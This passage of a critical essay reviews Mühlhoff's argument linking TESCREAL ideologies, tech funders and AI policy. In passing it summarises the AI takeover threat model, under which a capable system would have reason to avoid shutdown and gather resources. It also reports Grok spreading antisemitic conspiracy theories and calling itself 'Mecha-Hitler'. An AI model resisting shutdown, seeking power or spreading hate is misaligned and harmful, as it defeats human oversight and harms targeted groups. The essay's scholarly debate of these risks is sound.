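Crary and Gleiberman, rather than Mühlhoff, describe the donations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group. According to Crary, Musk gave the institute $14 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021. In 2022 Musk also called Bostrom's paper on the cost of delaying space settlement "likely the most important paper ever written" and said that MacAskill's book closely matched his own philosophy. Crary concludes that such funding buys intellectual credibility and influence at centres of power. Gleiberman thinks the movement's agenda reflects its funders' financial interests in AI, biotechnology, cryptocurrency and prediction markets.

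The gifts don't show that anyone paid for a conclusion. Bostrom published the argument in 2003 that Musk admired, before longtermism had a name or rich patrons. But donors can shape a debate without corrupting anybody. If a hundred young philosophers start with a hundred different ideas, and billionaires pay for institutes where five of them can work, those five will publish more and train more students. After twenty years the public will think of their ideas as the serious ones, even though all five were sincere throughout. This is the best argument about philanthropic power that Mühlhoff could make.

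The donors' financial interest is less clear than Gleiberman suggests. Tallinn pays for research on the dangers of AI, but he also stands to profit from building it, because he led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Yet some of the work he supports could cost investors a great deal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he backs, used an open letter to ask AI companies to pause their largest training runs. Musk, who had also given money to the institute, signed the letter but founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year, so his gifts evidently did not commit him to the institute's programme.

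### Allies who attack each other

Mokre says that adherents of TESCREAL play only marginal roles in both the technology industry and the Trump administration. He doesn't think this invalidates the book, because TESCREAL ideas still influence both groups and because Mühlhoff also documents the direct merger of investors and government. But if the argument depends mainly on that merger, the seven currents matter much less to it than the eighteen pages on them suggest. Mokre finds the change in Trump's backers more telling. Trump relied mainly on fossil fuel and property companies in his first term, and technology firms have more money and more influence over their customers. Mokre notes that Mühlhoff doesn't draw this conclusion.

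Some of the people in Mühlhoff's argument openly oppose each other. Crary divides them into "doomers", who think AGI could kill everyone unless its builders take care, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible, and she sees a shift towards the accelerationists in Trump's second term. The n-tv report *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) is about billionaires who believe in progress at any cost. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Walli counts among the helpers of Trump's politics, is an accelerationist. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) puts "existential risk" first in a list of ideas that he says have demoralised society, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder". But Andreessen also lists Nick Land and the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil among his "patron saints". His manifesto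 therefore supports Mühlhoff on neoreaction and transhumanism but contradicts him on the people who worry about existential risk.

In 2006, Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference on transhumanist themes, with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In the notes to her podcast interview with Mühlhoff, the author Katharina Nocun mentions Thiel's more recent belief that AI regulation and the coming of the Antichrist are linked. In his 2025 lectures on the subject, Thiel gave Yudkowsky as an example of the sort of person the Antichrist might be.

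Trump's officials have since clashed with Anthropic, whose founders had early ties to effective altruism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by attacking its "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Mühlhoff could reply that Anthropic was already selling to the military and was arguing only about terms. Even so, a company with effective altruist roots resisted the government over surveillance and violence, which are central to his account of fascism.

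Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the largest donor to effective altruist causes, also doesn't fit Mühlhoff's account. He pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

Kremers argues that Mühlhoff groups cyberlibertarians and neoreactionaries together and so fails to explain why the technology elite is moving to the right. The timing supports Kremers, since Thiel, Musk and Yudkowsky had been discussing AGI for years before Musk backed Trump in 2024. An interest in AGI therefore can't by itself explain the shift. Taxes, regulation, government contracts and conflicts with employees are more obvious possible causes.

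### Whether this amounts to one ideology

The currents share the premise that AGI is possible and would change everything, but people who accept it can want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks states should stop the research, by force if necessary, while Andreessen thinks nobody should slow it down. Readers therefore can't predict what either man will do from a category that includes both, even if it describes what they talk about.

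Common funders and old acquaintances are evidence of a shared milieu. They explain how ideas travelled from a 1990s mailing list to an Oxford institute, and why the same few dozen people keep reappearing. To show a common ideology, Mühlhoff would also need evidence that these people still cooperate, or that someone who adopts one current usually adopts the others. Musk's circle may be the best place to look, but even there Ranger and Ranger (2025), in *Muskian Futurism*, find overlapping strands, including futurism, cyberlibertarianism, neoreaction, white supremacism and self-interest, linked by a shared diagnosis of the world.

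Mühlhoff's position is easier to defend using the looser sense of "ideology" from *The Ethics of AI*, where an ideology is whatever makes an arrangement of power look natural. Doomers and accelerationists both tell the public that AGI is coming and that its builders control humanity's fate. This may increase the builders' authority whichever side wins the argument, even if neither side intends it. Hostility between the two camps is therefore no objection to his position. Far-right coalitions have often been full of hostility too, and a 2025 essay in the German monthly Blätter opens with the question of how nationalists devoted to native soil came to adore Silicon Valley's builders of rockets and brain chips.

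But that defence leaves effective altruism with no special place in the argument, because any excited talk about AI could have the same effect on the builders' authority. Mühlhoff may be moving in this direction himself. The summary of his interview with Glösel (2026), in *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger*, describes the new fascism as more a process than an ideology. Researchers can follow such a process through contracts, appointments and access to government data without knowing what the people involved believe about the distant future.

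## How he says talk of superintelligence steers AI research and policy

Mühlhoff uses the term genius AI for the picture of AI that people already have in mind when they talk about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *The Ethics of AI*, he traces this picture to the way people used computers in the last century. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms and has to tell which is which. The interrogator must guess at the intelligence behind the messages from the text alone. Similarly, Garry Kasparov knew IBM's chess computer Deep Blue only by its moves when he played it.

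People readily assume that a machine that converses with them is intelligent. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that turned a user's statements into questions, as some psychotherapists do. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Mühlhoff calls the assumption behind such reactions "locationism", the belief that intelligence is a property inside the machine.

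People who imagine AI as a mind in a box can also imagine it escaping and seizing power, or solving all our problems. Mühlhoff calls the resulting debate a "schrilles Wechselspiel", a shrill back-and-forth between visions of extinction and fantasies of salvation. apabiz, a Berlin archive that monitors the far right, quotes the phrase in its magazine issue *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Both sides of the debate assume that a machine mind will decide humanity's future, which makes the companies building it seem more important than anyone else.

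Meanwhile, Mühlhoff argues, the public overlooks the systems that already affect it. Most of them run out of sight in data centres, where they help determine who gets a job interview, what an insurance policy costs or which news a user sees. A rejected applicant may never learn that the software exists.

apabiz ties this argument to longtermism, as a focus on the future that distracts from AI's present social and ecological effects. That wording is the archive's own, and *The Ethics of AI* makes the argument without the term.

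### Aligning machines or aligning companies

Mühlhoff places two problems that AI safety researchers work on within machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral judgement. The control problem is how people could stay in charge of a machine more capable than they are, and the value alignment problem is how to make its decisions fit human values. He objects that both rest on the idea of genius AI, because they treat the system as an independent agent and leave out the people and businesses that run it. He says they also shift the trouble with AI into "an imagined future".

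He also objects to the phrase "human values", asking whose values these are and who is posing the question. He would rather apply the word "alignment" to the companies that build and sell AI, and writes that making them align "means regulating the industry". He likewise wants AI ethicists to move beyond debates about alignment and promises of technical fixes, according to a short summary of the book's conclusion, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025).

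Mokre opens his review with a case that supports this. In mid-2025, after an update for "less political correctness", Musk's chatbot Grok spread antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "Mecha-Hitler". Musk has often said that he intervenes in Grok's calibration, especially its politics. Even if an engineer could call the episode a failure of alignment, a better technique would only have helped Musk get the chatbot he wanted, and its users had no say in what that was.

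Regulators also need engineers, however. A parliament can ban chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a company can comply only if its staff know how to reliably prevent a model from doing so. Working out how to do this is alignment research, and people can do it without believing that the model is a moral agent.

The case for worrying about a takeover also doesn't depend on machines resembling people. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the two ideas it usually rests on. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system could pursue something no human would care about. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that almost any final goal gives such a system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources.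 The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which is frightening because it is so unlike us. Mühlhoff's charge of anthropomorphism applies much better to ELIZA's users than to this argument.

Mühlhoff's own concept of AI as a network that exploits human skills could improve the study of alignment. Companies make chatbots behave partly by paying people to rate and label text. In 2023 Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse, so that the company could teach its software to recognise such material. A researcher who treats alignment as a purely mathematical problem won't notice these workers.

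But Mühlhoff seldom addresses AI safety researchers' own arguments. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it. He concedes that there are good reasons to spend the money elsewhere if the risk is imaginary, but a real risk would remain real even if the subject suits AI companies.

### Whether the future crowds out the present

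The claim about distraction is easier to test. Häggström points out that attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. If newspapers print a fixed 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 more on extinction mean 20 fewer on discrimination. But if stories about extinction get more people interested in AI and the total rises to 140, coverage of both can grow.

He cites two early studies from 2023. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding after that spring's open letters on existential risk, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year. The letters may not have been the cause, since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model at about the same time, which drew more attention to every question about AI. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling the problems AI ethicists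 work on.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a much larger test in 2025. In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

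This experiment is strong evidence against the idea that stories of doom make the public forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because someone answering a survey can worry about two things at once, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiment also doesn't fully test Mühlhoff's claim that talk of genius AI keeps people from recognising the harm at all. A participant may tell a researcher that she is very worried about biased algorithms and still not realise that the letter stopping her benefits came from a biased algorithm.

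AlgorithmWatch gives a different reason for thinking that the two concerns conflict. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that research on present and future dangers could in theory be complementary. They argue that in practice it isn't, because no present harm can compete with extinction in longtermists' expected-value calculations. They add that this method favours dangers with a short, simple causal path. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, a weak democracy might fail to cooperate with others, and that failure might leave humanity unable to deal with a mortal threat. Loi and colleagues consider this path about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

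Their objection works against longtermists who reason this way about AI, but many people fear AI for simpler reasons. A 1% chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Someone who believes the chance is that high, and that the danger could arrive within ten years, needs no theory about future generations to worry about AI. Häggström therefore wants to drop the usual distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" risks from AI. He also found that demands for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. In his experience, AI safety researchers hardly ever object to work on bias or privacy.

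### Who sets the agenda

A theory can direct money and laws even if it has little effect on public opinion. Mühlhoff touches on this in a note about the term "frontier AI", which people use for the most capable general-purpose models. He says that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak originally promoted it around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which Musk attended. The term is slightly older, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had founded a "Frontier Model Forum" that July. This supports Mühlhoff's argument better than his own account does, because it means Sunak's government was using a word that the companies had already adopted for themselves.

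Loi and colleagues, who are critics of the movement, offer more evidence. They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The British government's Alignment Project pools money from states, companies, venture capital and philanthropists for similar work. Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship that placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024.

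The sum is small compared with what companies spend on building AI but large for a young academic field. It has surely affected which questions researchers ask, since a doctoral student who wants to study alignment can find a grant more easily than before. The fellowship shows only that people from these circles had access to a senator. The Senate forums produced a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no comprehensive law.

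Campaigners for AI safety had more success in California. In September 2025 the governor signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law took effect in January 2026. An AI safety group had co-sponsored a stricter bill the year before, but several large companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies may welcome talk about extinction, but many of them resist when legislators turn it into obligations. This casts doubt on the claim by Loi and colleagues that longtermists concentrate on risks that don't threaten current business models.

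European law covers both kinds of danger. Under the EU's AI Act, employers, banks and police forces face strict rules on software that sorts people, and developers of the most powerful models must assess what the law calls systemic risks. The rules for powerful models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on software that sorts people. Mühlhoff could fairly point out that the rules for powerful models came first. However, the Commission's stated reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the burden on business, not fear of superintelligence.

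Since 2025, economic competition has been the main rival to AI's present harms on the political agenda. apabiz observes that the yearly international AI summits have shifted from discussing regulation to a contest between nations for investment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict regulation.

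These people and companies are central to Mühlhoff's political argument, and they mostly want politicians to stop talking about catastrophe, though promises of salvation still suit them. His account of the two alternating stories therefore needs correcting for the years since Trump's return, because the story of salvation now has much stronger backing from government and investors.

### The winter that has not come

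Mühlhoff also treats AGI as speculation. In Mokre's summary, the 2025 paperback describes three "summers" in which researchers and investors expected AI to transform society. In the 1960s the excitement was about programs such as ELIZA, and in the 1980s about expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as long chains of if-then rules. The third summer began in the 2010s. Mühlhoff sees no reason why another winter shouldn't follow, but fears that governments and companies will first rebuild society in the direction of fascism.

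Progress since then has made his expectation look much less likely. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

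The model still fails at most of the projects, and freelance work on a computer is only part of what people do. But the result is a different kind of evidence from the forecasts that critics usually attack. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities people assign to AGI are personal judgements, which researchers collect by polling experts about something unprecedented. On the index, people compare the model's finished work with a human's. Somebody who expects AI to do most computer-based jobs before long is now extending a measured trend rather than merely fantasising, though the trend could stop and doesn't show that AI will seize power.

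Recent AI products weaken one of Mühlhoff's objections to genius AI. In *The Ethics of AI*, which he finished in 2024, he writes that the picture of intelligent autonomous agents "does not reflect the status quo of AI technology at all". He was right about the systems he had in mind, such as search engines, credit scores and targeted advertising. But companies now also sell agents that take on a project, work through it and deliver the result. The word "agent" describes what these systems do, although they still depend on human data and labour.

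Mühlhoff's worry about power remains just as urgent. If software can complete two in five freelance projects, its owners gain an advantage over the designers and programmers who used to do them, some of whose past work probably went into training it. His definition of AI as a project to capture people's skills fits this situation well. He could drop his prediction of an AI winter and keep the rest of his critique, since he says it makes no practical difference whether machines can really think.

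Even a financial crash might not help. Mühlhoff recalls that the dotcom crash bankrupted many internet companies around 2000, and that survivors such as Amazon and Google then grew into giants. A crash in AI could likewise leave a few rich companies with everyone else's models, data centres and staff.

### What he proposes

Mühlhoff's alternative begins with collective responsibility, an idea he takes from the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Hannah Arendt. While a court asks who caused a particular harm in the past, he wants citizens to ask what their shared habits make possible in the future, as they might with climate change. He writes that no single user can change the system, yet companies depend on millions of users taking part. He therefore doesn't expect much from individuals who delete Google from their phones. He wants them to press for regulation as voters, and he wants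 politicians to learn enough about the industry's business models to write it.

According to Mokre, Mühlhoff adds a political strategy in the paperback, based largely on the British journalist Paul Mason. He argues that left-wing and conservative democrats should defend the rule of law together, and identify and isolate anti-democratic forces. Mokre couldn't tell whether he means only fascists or also groups on the far left. Mühlhoff sees no point in fighting AI as such. He wants democrats to take over the debate about AI, treat the technology as something they can shape, and refuse to accept concentrated power or growing inequality as its natural consequences.

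Mühlhoff wants preventive regulation of predictive software, with rules in place before companies misuse it, which is hard to reconcile with his impatience towards AI safety. Safety researchers want the same approach to systems that people might be unable to control. He would need to show that such a loss of control is too unlikely to deserve any precaution, and he hasn't. Loi and colleagues have a more defensible position, because they put rights and democratic control first but also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Some measures would address both dangers. Independent auditors with access to a company's models can look for discrimination and dangerous abilities, and a duty to report serious incidents helps regulators with either.

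A survey of far-right magazines by apabiz lends some support to his warning about leaving the debate to the right. In 2025 an author in the German weekly Junge Freiheit complained of the right's "resounding silence" on AI (in translation), while others there called for more investment and fewer rules. Martin Sellner, a leading Austrian activist of the Identitarian movement, wants the right to oppose AI in public while using it for propaganda. He links resistance to AI with resistance to immigration, treating AI and immigration as symptoms of uprooting. Hostility to technology companies therefore doesn't protect people against the far right, which can recruit those who fear AI as well as those who admire it.
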